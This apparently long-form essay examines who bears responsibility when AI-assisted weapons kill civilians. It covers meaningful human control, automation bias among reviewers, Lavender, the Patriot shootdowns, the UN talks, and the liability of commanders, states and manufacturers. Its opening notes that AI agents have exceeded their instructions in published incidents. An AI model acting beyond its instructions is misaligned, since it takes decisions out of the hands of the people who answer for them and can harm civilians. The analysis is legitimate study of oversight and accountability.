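Wrongful deaths with no one to blame should be rare if armies are careful. They occur only when a weapon does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and careful people had no reason to expect it. The excuse that there was no reason to expect it is already weak for AI agents, which have exceeded their instructions in published incidents. It also fails after the first such strike, because everyone who uses the munition from then on has been warned, though a thousand copies may already be in the air that night.

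In the third version, a minister wants the munitions in the valley within six weeks, so the programme office cancels the winter trials. A tester records this in an annex, but the official who approves the weapon reads only the summary. The sergeant gets two days of training. A munition then misidentifies a snow-covered milk lorry as a launcher.

Nobody knew that this would happen, but only because the people in charge had cancelled the test that would have shown it, so their ignorance is a poor excuse. The minister could reply that enemy launchers were killing people every night and that more would have died during a delay. That might justify fielding the munitions early, but not using them in snow, where nobody had tested them.

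So this version has no culpability gap, although it may look more like one than the others do. The minister never mentioned winter trials, the programme office met its deadline, and the official relied on the summary. The sergeant, who had the least power to change any of this, is one of Devitt's cooked apples. The people who can order an inquiry may also have set the deadline, which would give them a reason to call the death an accident. An independent investigator could start by asking who received the annex and what they did next.

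## When approving a machine's recommendation makes a person responsible

The official who approved the munitions could have read the annex but chose to read only the summary. Officers who approve individual targets may have only a summary to read.

Suppose an army requires two officers to approve each strike that its targeting software recommends. The software labels a warehouse on the edge of a town as a rocket store. A major reviews the recommendation first. She has 40 minutes, a week of overhead images and the phone number of the analyst who covers the town, but she only glances at the latest image before approving. The recommendation then goes to a captain at another headquarters. His screen shows a map reference, the words "rocket store" and a confidence score of 94%, and he has 20 seconds before the next recommendation appears. He approves it too. The warehouse holds flour, and the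 bomb kills four bakery workers.

The two approvals are identical in the log, but the captain could not have found the mistake however hard he tried. The major would have found it if she had looked, because the images showed flour sacks on the loading bay on three mornings that week.

### Five conditions for a responsible approval

Fixing one problem with the captain's position can leave others. If someone adds the images to his screen, he has access to the knowledge he needs, but he can't study a week of images in 20 seconds. If he also gets 40 minutes, he may still not recognise flour sacks from above, because nobody has taught him to read such images. With training he spots the sacks, but he approves the attack anyway because his commander removes officers who reject more than 2% of recommendations. Without that pressure he has a real choice, but he may still lack a way to stop the attack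 if a bakery van pulls up while the aircraft is on its way.

Approving a machine's recommendation makes a person responsible only if they have knowledge, time, competence, a real option to refuse and some means to intervene afterwards. These conditions are a more detailed version of what Devitt requires for moral responsibility.

How much the officer must know is open to dispute. An officer does need evidence that the software did not produce, and some idea of how often the software is wrong and what it tends to confuse. The major did not need to know how the software had picked out the warehouse, only what was in it, and she had images that could have shown her. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* therefore goes too far when it argues that officers who approve such targets verify nothing, because they cannot inspect the reasoning behind a recommendation.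 A score of 94% is not independent evidence, and it does not show how often the software is wrong or what it confuses. If only 80 of every 100 targets with that score are genuine, the score makes the captain more confident than he should be.

These conditions may seem to excuse the captain too easily. He knew that he had checked nothing, and by approving he signalled to everyone else that he had. If he could have refused without serious consequences, he is to blame for approving, much as a pharmacist is to blame for signing prescriptions she has not read. Ignorance and haste excuse him only to the extent that he had no reasonable alternative. The option to refuse therefore matters more than the other conditions, but an army can easily show that option on the screen and still punish anyone who uses it.

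A decision that meets all five conditions is a person's own, but it can still be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. He authorised his men to fire, they hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Ramos knew where his information came from and could have held fire, so the decision was his in a way that the captain's was not. It is much less clear that he deserved blame, since all his evidence agreed. He now thinks that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but that it should never make the decision in close ground combat.

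### Two tests of meaningful human control

The captain lacked what people usually call meaningful human control, which is enough involvement by a person in the use of force for the outcome to be properly that person's doing. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. Governments found it easy to support, partly because it left open what counted as meaningful.

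The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two tests for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

A system passes the tracking test if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The army has reasons to destroy rocket stores and to spare bakeries. If the software reacted only to the shape of the building and the lorries outside, it fails the test, because it would have made the same recommendation whatever was in the sacks.

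Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system, understands what it can do, and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The captain doesn't qualify, but the major, an engineer or the official who certified the software might.

These tests do not require anyone to approve each strike. A well-tested weapon could be under meaningful human control with nobody watching it. Software that waits for the captain's approval is not under such control, so having a person at the end of the process is not enough, contrary to a common assumption. But the tests assess the whole arrangement of people and machines, which makes them less useful for judging one officer. An outcome may pass the tracing test because a single engineer understands the software thoroughly, even though that gives the captain no more control.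 It is also unclear whose reasons the system should track when the commander, the government and the law conflict.

### Miller's alternative

Miller, a US Army lawyer, argues in *Command Responsibility* (2021) that the ambiguity of "meaningful human control" can help diplomats agree but makes the phrase of little use as a legal obligation. He points out that commanders have never controlled every pull of a trigger, but they answer for how they plan an operation and restrain their forces. He therefore defines meaningful human control as "the control necessary to facilitate responsible command".

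An autonomous weapon must therefore be designed so that commanders can understand what it can and cannot do and explain this to their troops. Commanders must at least be able to limit where and for how long it operates. If it does something unexpected, they must be able to find out why.

Miller imagines a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes other vehicles for them slightly more often than a person would. A commander might use it on roads far from any town, when there is little traffic, with roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, she might also need to mark hospitals and crowded districts as places where it may not fire. In the town itself, a person might have to supervise each attack. If jamming could cut that person off from the weapon, the commander would have to be able to set it beforehand to stop attacking when it lost contact. She needs more control as the danger to civilians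 grows, and less as the weapon becomes more reliable.

This gives an investigator something definite to check. The demand for an explanation may be the hardest to meet, because engineers often cannot reconstruct why a neural network produced a particular result. Miller accepts that if they cannot, commanders would probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. He deals only briefly with weapons that wait for human approval, which he does not count as autonomous, so his argument does not cover the captain, but his reasoning extends to that case easily enough. Human review is one of the measures a commander takes to prevent unlawful attacks, and a commander who relies on a review that cannot work has not really taken that measure.

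### The wording of the UN talks

Diplomats have argued over the same problem for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. Under the draft, a human should assess the legal obligations, and states should limit the weapon's targets, duration, area and number of attacks and ensure that it cannot significantly alter its own mission without human intervention.

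"Context-appropriate" is as flexible as "appropriate" in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and as hard to pin down.

At the group's last session, which ended in September 2026, the chair proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, shows that delegates thought the word order mattered a great deal. Israel welcomed the change because the old wording could suggest that someone must control the weapon continuously. Pakistan feared that with "human" attached only to "judgment", a machine might count as controlling itself.

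They also disagreed about what must happen after launch. Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgment while the weapon operates. Singapore objected that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds, so nobody could intervene meaningfully. Norway read the proposal more narrowly, as requiring that someone be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon whenever the law calls for one. The Red Cross took a middle position, arguing that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

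The point most relevant to the captain came from Pakistan, which distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. If care were enough, a diligent commander would satisfy the rule whatever her weapon could do. A conscientious captain with 20 seconds may take great care and still have almost no capacity to act.

The knowledge condition changed from draft to draft. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* that negotiators had deleted a call for a weapon's effects to be predictable and explainable to those responsible for using it. A similar requirement had returned by August, which the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed in a working paper (ICRC, 2026). The negotiating group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands,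 described a requirement that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control.

Governments met again in November to decide what to do with the report. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The conference works by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement that most support. It agreed on 21 November to start drafting rules, and *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules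 without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat) reports that experts have two years to write them. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) describes a watered-down agreement that did not settle whether the rules will be binding. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

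Any such rules may do little to help the captain. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day of the September session that the group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do. An army therefore could not exclude a weapon from the description merely by having someone approve its attacks. But the captain's software isn't covered because it only recommends targets and cannot attack anything, even if people almost always follow its recommendations.

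### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave many of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system and let them change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

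The participants were members of the public, so the results are weak evidence of how often trained officers would make the same error. The results do suggest that a short introductory course could make reviewers worse, by teaching them enough to trust a system but not enough to doubt it.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues published a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others, although they were free to ignore the advice. Diagnosing written cases is very different from choosing targets, but the trial did test professionals on their own subject.

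Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted 60 to 80% of demonstrably wrong recommendations. Reviewers who behaved like that would catch only 20 to 40% of the machine's mistakes. In the invented example of a munition near a border, referral was worth the delay if the reviewer caught at least a quarter of the mistakes, so review would be worthwhile at 40% but not at 20%. How many mistakes people catch depends heavily on the task, so an army would have to measure its own reviewers.

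A military command could test whether its officers catch a machine's mistakes by planting errors. Airport security software inserts false images of weapons into X-ray displays to test whether screeners notice them. A targeting staff could similarly add known mistakes, such as a bakery labelled as a military target, to the queue of recommendations, provided that a separate safeguard removed them before anyone could act on them. If the officers approved nine out of ten planted errors, their commander could no longer count their approval as a safeguard.

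### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the jet's identification signal was not working. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the jet changed course.

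The crew were trained soldiers who could have held their fire, so they met some of the conditions for a responsible approval. But they had little time, and they lacked information that might have contradicted the software, partly because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Their competence also fell short, because they had learned more about operating the system than about questioning it. Waiting was dangerous too, because Iraq was firing ballistic missiles at the troops the Patriots protected, and a crew who hesitated over a real missile might have let it through.

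Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the crew were tracking what looked like a ballistic missile when an officer ordered the launchers into a "ready" state. The system was in automatic mode, in which, Miller explains, a Patriot attacks unless its operator stops it, so the order let it fire. People had made a decision that led to the launch without realising it, so it is hard to call the order an approval.

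### Twenty seconds

The best-known claim about hurried review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to +972 Magazine, marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham based his April 2024 report on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Officers also told Abraham that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

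The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Abraham's sources were anonymous, but they described their own work, and the army had an obvious interest in denying what they said. Its denial also does not establish how long analysts spent on each target, which is the most important point, because it cites only a rule that they must examine every one. The army could settle this by publishing the times from its logs. If the sources were right, the check could catch a woman marked as a fighter but would miss nearly every man marked wrongly.

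Reviewers can have very little time even if nobody orders them to hurry. Suppose ten reviewers each spend eight hours a day checking targets, for a total of 4,800 minutes. The number of reviewers is invented, but 1,000 targets a day is realistic. Responsible Statecraft notes that US Central Command reported striking more than that in 24 hours of the war with Iran. The highest figure in the table matches the number of targets that Manson said Maven could process in a day.

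| Targets a day | Average time per target | Average time if two reviewers check each target |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 160 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1,000 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| 5,000 | 58 seconds | 29 seconds |

If a proper check takes half an hour, these reviewers can handle 160 targets a day, and 1,000 targets would need 63 reviewers. Requiring a second approval halves the time available for each check and may encourage each officer to rely on the other. The major may have glanced at one image because she knew someone else would look later, while the captain may have assumed the major had already studied every image.

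Averages can mislead, because some targets need much less work than others. If analysts had already studied 800 of the 1,000 targets and reviewers needed only a minute to confirm each of those, they would have 20 minutes for each of the remaining 200. This is sensible as long as someone other than the software decides which targets are easy. The flour warehouse, with its score of 94%, would probably have received only a one-minute review.

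### The moral crumple zone

After the bombing, the army suspends the captain and sends the other reviewers on a refresher course, but the software keeps producing recommendations every 20 seconds.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like the captain's a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a person working with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and those who built it. The person blamed is usually the one nearest the accident, even if they had little control over what happened.

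One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control room light led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. The operators then made the accident worse by reducing the flow of water, and many people blamed human error.

Elish's "crumple zone" overlaps with Devitt's "cooked apples", which describes how decent people come to fail, but Elish's term is about who benefits when those people take the blame. A person is a crumple zone only when their share of the blame greatly exceeds the control they had. The major was as close to the bombing as the captain, but she had the time and the evidence to prevent it, so blaming her does not make her a crumple zone.

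In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### What comes with the post

An army could reply that the captain accepted the job. Officers take on burdens that would be unfair to impose on others, and they often have to decide quickly on poor information. If a lack of time excused them, few would be responsible for their decisions in war. Ramos didn't mention the smoke, the exhaustion or the snipers' reports when he told his commander whose decision it had been, and many soldiers would have thought less of him if he had.

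This is a good argument for making the captain accountable, which means he owes his superiors and the bakers' families an account of what he saw and why he approved. It is a weaker argument for blaming him, because nobody can accept a duty to do the impossible. A ship's master accepts responsibility for steering safely, but not if the owners have secretly removed the rudder. The Australian doctrine that treats responsibility and authority as inseparable leads to the same conclusion. What the officer knew when he took the post also matters. Someone who volunteers to review targets after seeing the pace has accepted more responsibility than a conscript who discovers it on his first night.

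The captain could at least have told his commander that he could not check what he was approving. If he did so twice and nothing changed, most of the blame shifts to the commander. If he said nothing for months because the work was easy, he still bears much of it.

### Who set the pace

Suppose a general decided that ten people would review 1,000 targets a day. She didn't see the recommendation about the warehouse, but she could have calculated how much time the reviewers would have for each target. Miller points out that commanders must seek out information that is reasonably available to them, and that responsibility does not stop at the lowest level of command. He thinks a higher commander may face discipline if their headquarters gave a misleading account of a weapon's reliability. The same reasoning should apply to a general who presents a 20-second glance as human review.

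An investigator who traces responsibility upwards could end up blaming everybody. The general may have been following a minister's order to end the rocket attacks within a week, and the minister may have been answering to frightened voters. It helps to ask who at each level could have added reviewers, slowed the queue or removed the software, and what that person knew about how the reviews were going. The captain could do none of these things. The general could have done at least one, and if the minister refused her request for more staff, he has to answer for refusing it. None of this reduces the major's share, because she had 40 minutes and did not use them.

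The general might say, like the minister who rushed the munitions into service, that more people would have died if she had waited. In an emergency, a commander may be justified in striking with less review than usual, as long as she still takes the feasible precautions the law requires. But she has then made that choice herself and should put her name to it. The record for the warehouse would show that she had authorised strikes based on software recommendations after a 20-second check, and would not include the captain's approval as proof that someone had examined the target.

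## How the law assigns liability to commanders, states and makers

A prosecutor can start with a log that records which general authorised 20-second checks, but that record does not make her a criminal. Her government may owe compensation for a death even if nobody committed a crime.

Suppose an army tests a loitering munition in open desert, where its software rarely confuses missile launchers with lorries or fuel tankers. Officials correctly approve it for use only in open desert. The enemy then starts hiding launchers in a town, so a colonel moves the munitions there without asking for a new review. A lieutenant launches them on the colonel's orders. One munition mistakes a long bus with luggage on its roof for a launcher and kills 11 passengers.

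The desert trials were conducted honestly, but they included no buses. Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not show how the same model will perform in new circumstances.

### What the attackers must have known

The best-known definition of criminal intent in war comes from the *Rome Statute*, the treaty under which the International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for war crimes. The United States has not joined the court. The court's prosecutors can charge only human beings, so neither a munition nor the company that made it could stand trial there.

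Under Article 30, a prosecutor must normally prove both intent and knowledge. People intend an act if they mean to do it, and they intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They have knowledge if they are aware of a relevant fact, such as that a vehicle is carrying civilians, or are aware that a consequence will normally follow from what they do.

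The colonel and the lieutenant meant to attack a launcher and did not know that the target was a bus. Article 32 of the International Criminal Court's treaty excuses a mistake of fact if it negates the mental element of the crime, as theirs does. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, though judges may doubt a defendant who claims to have made a very foolish one. Most machine errors fall below the criminal threshold because the people involved wanted to hit a lawful target and did not know that the weapon would hit something else.

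A person who knowingly accepts too much harm has no such excuse. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) describes an Israeli strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. According to the press reports it cites, an experimental AI tool located him from his phone calls, and officers approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several blocks of flats. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. AI seems to complicate accountability rather little here, although the paper presents the case as an example of that problem. The tool found the right man, and people who knew about the flats decided to go ahead. A court would have to ask whether they knew that the harm would be clearly excessive, just as it would if an informer had found him.

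Suppose a tester had warned the colonel by email that in towns the software mistakes one bus in 20 for a launcher. If 60 buses pass during the mission, it has about a 95% chance of misidentifying at least one. The colonel would not know which one, but a prosecutor could argue that he was aware that civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. If the tester's figure were one in 100, the chance would be about 45%, and at one in 1,000 it would be about 6%. At 45%, the colonel would be taking an appalling risk, but it would be hard to say that he *knew* civilians would die.

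Lawyers call this recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway. They disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) argues that it generally is, citing a Red Cross commentary and judgments of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which treated reckless acts as "wilful". She sees an easy case where someone recklessly deploys an autonomous weapon that cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones in a city. The colonel who ignored a warning of one in 100 comes close to that.

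The Rome Statute's wording is stricter, and the court's judges have interpreted it differently. In 2007 one chamber held that Article 30 covers people who knowingly accept a risk. Another chamber rejected that reading in 2009, and the appeals judges have since required virtual certainty. Scharf and Bazzy write in one footnote that recklessness is typically not enough for many international crimes, but in another they cite a scholar who thinks Article 30 can include it.

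Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", so prosecutors can still argue that a particular crime has a lower standard. Crootof notes that national law in Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allows prosecutions for war crimes committed through negligence, or failing to guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller doubts that autonomous weapons create a special accountability problem. A soldier who attacks a vehicle honestly believing it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, so Heller thinks autonomous weapons matter only if they leave a larger accountability gap than human soldiers do. Bo replies that nobody has good figures on human targeting errors for that comparison. She also thinks people too readily call failures of a whole system "mistakes".

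Heller is right about the law as it stands, but the bus case also supports Bo, because the most important decision was the colonel's choice to use the munitions in a town. Courts have had little chance to consider such cases. Bo wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI targeting system.

The rule on knowledge also gives commanders a reason to stay ignorant, since a colonel who never opens the tester's email faces less legal risk than one who reads it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that intent, knowledge and recklessness become harder to prove when a machine behaves unpredictably.

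### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their forces, and ignorance is a weaker defense under it. The modern doctrine dates to the 1945 trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops had committed atrocities in the Philippines. An American military commission sentenced him to death without direct evidence linking him to his soldiers' crimes. Later tribunals have rejected a standard that strict.

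Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander is liable for a crime by her forces only if she had effective control over them, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish what they did. The crime must have resulted from her failure to control them properly. It must also be shown that she knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known, and that she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent it, stop it or refer it for prosecution.

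Civilian superiors face a more lenient test. The International Criminal Court can convict them only if they knew about the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A defence minister who never asked about the munitions therefore faces less legal risk than a colonel who did the same.

The colonel does not meet these conditions, even though he controlled the munitions, should have known that nobody had tested them in towns, and did nothing to prevent the strike. A munition cannot commit a crime, so there was no crime for him to prevent. Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that command responsibility "would never be available" for fully autonomous weapons.

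The doctrine still applies when a person uses a machine to commit a crime. If the lieutenant saw that the vehicle was a bus and deliberately let the attack continue, she committed a war crime. A colonel who learned of it and did nothing could be liable as her superior.

Even if judges waived the need for a crime, they would have to decide what information puts a commander on notice. The Yugoslavia tribunal required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Crootof argues that a weapon's general unpredictability cannot be enough, since any soldier might also commit a crime one day. She quotes Human Rights Watch, which asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. If munitions run identical software, an unlawful act by one should put the commander on notice about all of them,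 since copies share their faults.

In his article for the Lieber Institute, Jenks extends his example of the two misidentified schools. The commander knows that the pilot and the AI system have each hit a school by mistake, but she sends them out again, and they keep striking the wrong buildings. Jenks thinks she is criminally liable if she knew or should have known what would happen and could have stopped it.

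That seems fair, but command responsibility is an awkward basis for it, because neither the pilot's honest mistake nor the machine's error is a crime. It is simpler to say that the commander herself launched an attack despite knowing what was likely to follow. Marco Sassòli, whom Crootof cites, similarly thinks that a commander's liability for an autonomous weapon would be closer to liability for her own act. If the colonel sends the munitions back to the same streets after the first strike, prosecutors should treat him as having attacked the second bus himself, and they then face the dispute over recklessness again.

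### The argument for "digital subordinates"

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to apply command responsibility to AI anyway. They are mainly concerned with decision-support systems such as Lavender, where they think human review has often become a formality. They would treat the system as a "digital subordinate" and adapt a commander's traditional duties to it. Instead of training a subordinate, commanders would have to ensure that the software was designed and tested properly and that its errors were corrected. To prevent violations, they would have to monitor the system and override it when necessary. When something went wrong, they would have to discipline the people behind the software.

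Like Miller, they expect commanders to seek out information, so the colonel should have asked where officials had approved the munitions for use. His failure to ask could make him a war criminal under this proposal. Scharf and Bazzy would extend the idea to programmers, procurement officers and operators, whom they regard as commanders of a kind because each has some authority over the system.

They also propose treating AI as a "digital co-perpetrator", so that people who knowingly contribute to its work could be accessories. Their model is the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014. Katanga had supplied weapons to a group that attacked the village of Bogoro. Although he did not carry out the killings himself, the judges found that he had contributed significantly to them and knew what the group was likely to do.

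Some scholars would prefer strict criminal liability, which requires no proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy reply that this would punish people who had done nothing culpable and would need new treaties, which governments are reluctant to sign. Judges could adapt the existing doctrines now. Doing so would also remove a reason to stay ignorant, since the colonel could no longer protect himself by leaving an email unopened.

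But calling software a subordinate still leaves no underlying crime, and Scharf and Bazzy themselves write that AI lacks agency and intent. Katanga's case is a poor match for the same reason. The men he armed shared a criminal purpose and he knew it, whereas everyone who worked on the munitions was trying to destroy launchers. Scharf and Bazzy would even extend accessory liability to people who only should have known about the danger, which goes well beyond Katanga's case. The Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and a defence lawyer would surely argue that treating software as a "digital subordinate" does this.

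Defining "commander" broadly enough to include programmers is difficult to justify when a programmer left the company two years ago, because she has no effective control if she cannot stop a munition or discipline anyone. It would be fairer to judge her by the care she took when she wrote the software.

Crootof also objects more generally to punishing negligence as a war crime. She argues that lethal accidents are so common in war that nearly every commander would be a criminal, and prosecutors' choices among them would look political. In her words, "if everyone is a criminal, no one is". Command responsibility already uses a standard close to negligence for human troops, as Scharf and Bazzy could point out, but it applies only after someone has committed a real crime. That greatly limits how many commanders it can reach.

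Jenks discusses a narrower proposal by the law professor Geoffrey Corn, who would hold testers and procurement officials criminally liable if they should have foreseen a dangerous fault and failed to limit it. The officials in the bus case would have a good defence, because they limited the munition to use in open desert.

The duties that Scharf and Bazzy list describe well what a careful commander does. To prosecute commanders who are careless, though, legislators would do better to define a new crime that doesn't treat the weapon as a soldier, such as recklessly using a weapon outside the conditions for which officials approved it.

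### Military discipline

Armed forces can punish a commander without proving a war crime. Under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, a service member is guilty of dereliction of duty if they had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it wilfully, through neglect or through culpable inefficiency. The duty can come from a regulation, an order or an established procedure.

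If the colonel is American, this charge fits his conduct far better than a charge of murdering civilians. The munition's approval covered only desert, and Directive 3000.09 would have required a new review before the move. A prosecutor would not have to show that the colonel foresaw a strike on a bus, only that he should have known about the restriction and neglected it. The colonel might reply that the approval was buried in a technical file and that his headquarters had told him the munitions were ready for any terrain. If that is true, much of the blame belongs to whoever told him.

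The lieutenant is probably not liable for dereliction unless her procedures required her to check the approved area before launch. Dereliction also does not cover people who do their best but fail through lack of ability, which would help an operator whose training was too short.

American military law has heavier charges for careless killing. In a 1979 decision that Crootof cites, a military court wrote that the services have a "special need" to punish deaths from simple negligence because carelessness with military equipment is so dangerous. But killing in combat is often lawful, so prosecutors bringing such a charge over a mistaken strike would first have to show that the killing was unlawful. Such a charge would be unusual.

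"Dereliction" describes what the colonel did wrong, though the word may sound weak for 11 deaths. He ignored a limit but did not set out to kill passengers.

The greater weakness of military discipline is that commanders control many of the cases, and some of them may have wanted the munitions in the town as badly as the colonel did. According to Crootof, the Navy never publicly punished anyone after the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. Military discipline also has little power over civilian engineers or ministers, and it gives the passengers' families no compensation and no say in the proceedings.

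### What a state owes

A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces even if they disobeyed orders, and a claimant does not have to identify the officer at fault. The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules in 2001, in articles that *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* treats as authoritative. Under these rules, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. It must then make full reparation by restoring what it can, paying compensation, or giving satisfaction, such as an apology.

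Attribution to the state is easy in the bus case. Crootof argues that a state should be responsible for an autonomous weapon it fields, whether people compare the weapon to a rifle or to a soldier. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) notes that the work of UN negotiators also reaffirms a state's responsibility for the AI it uses in armed conflict.

State responsibility requires a breach, which takes more argument to establish. International humanitarian law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and using the munitions in a town without ever testing them in one looks like a clear failure to do so. The state can be responsible for that failure even if no individual is guilty, so it doesn't matter whether the colonel, his staff or the ministry was most to blame. But if the army had tested the munitions thoroughly in towns and a freak reflection had still caused one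 to misidentify its target, the state could argue that its forces took every feasible precaution and broke no rule.

Even when a state has clearly broken the law, the victims' families may get little from it. Lawfare's *The Case for War Torts* explains that the law of state responsibility gives individual victims no right to compensation. The claim normally belongs to their government, which may not want to bring it, especially if it invited the foreign army in. The government may also struggle to find a court. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, needs the consent of both sides. By Crootof's count, only 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted its compulsory jurisdiction by 2016, and the United States, Russia and China were not among them.

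Iran sued the United States there over the airliner. The American government disputed the court's jurisdiction. In 1996, after the families had waited almost eight years, it settled for $61.8 million without admitting fault.

Suing a foreign army in ordinary courts is usually harder still. The US government, for example, keeps its immunity from claims that arise out of combat. *Tort Liability in Warfare (2024)* argues that the policy reasons given for states' near-blanket immunity do not justify it. Armies sometimes make voluntary payments instead. The United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007, according to a newspaper report that Crootof cites. These payments can reach people quickly, but families have no right to a payment or an explanation.

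### Suing the maker

A company can owe damages for a defective product without having intended any harm. Rethinking SLIC lists this among the advantages of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, for claims about autonomous weapons. The claimant must typically show that a defect in design or production, or the maker's failure to give a proper warning, caused the injury.

The munition's maker has a good defence. Its product performed well in the conditions officials approved it for, and the colonel used it elsewhere. The company would face a serious risk of liability if its engineers had known about the buses and told nobody, or if its sales staff had promised that the munition was ready for cities. A claimant might also argue that the company should have fitted the munition with a lock to stop it attacking outside the approved area.

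In the United States, a military contractor may have a special defence against liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash sued the maker because the escape hatch opened outwards. The government had ordered such a hatch. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is protected from such a claim if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and it warned the government about dangers the contractor knew of.

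In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court restated the limits of this defence in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. The case arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan by a subcontractor's Afghan employee, who was secretly working for the Taliban. Winston Hencely, a soldier who tried to stop him, was permanently injured. The Army found that the contractor, Fluor, had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. Lower courts dismissed Hencely's claim because Fluor was working under military command in a war zone. The justices ruled six to three that this did not bar the claim, and that a contractor can still be sued over conduct the government neither ordered nor authorised.

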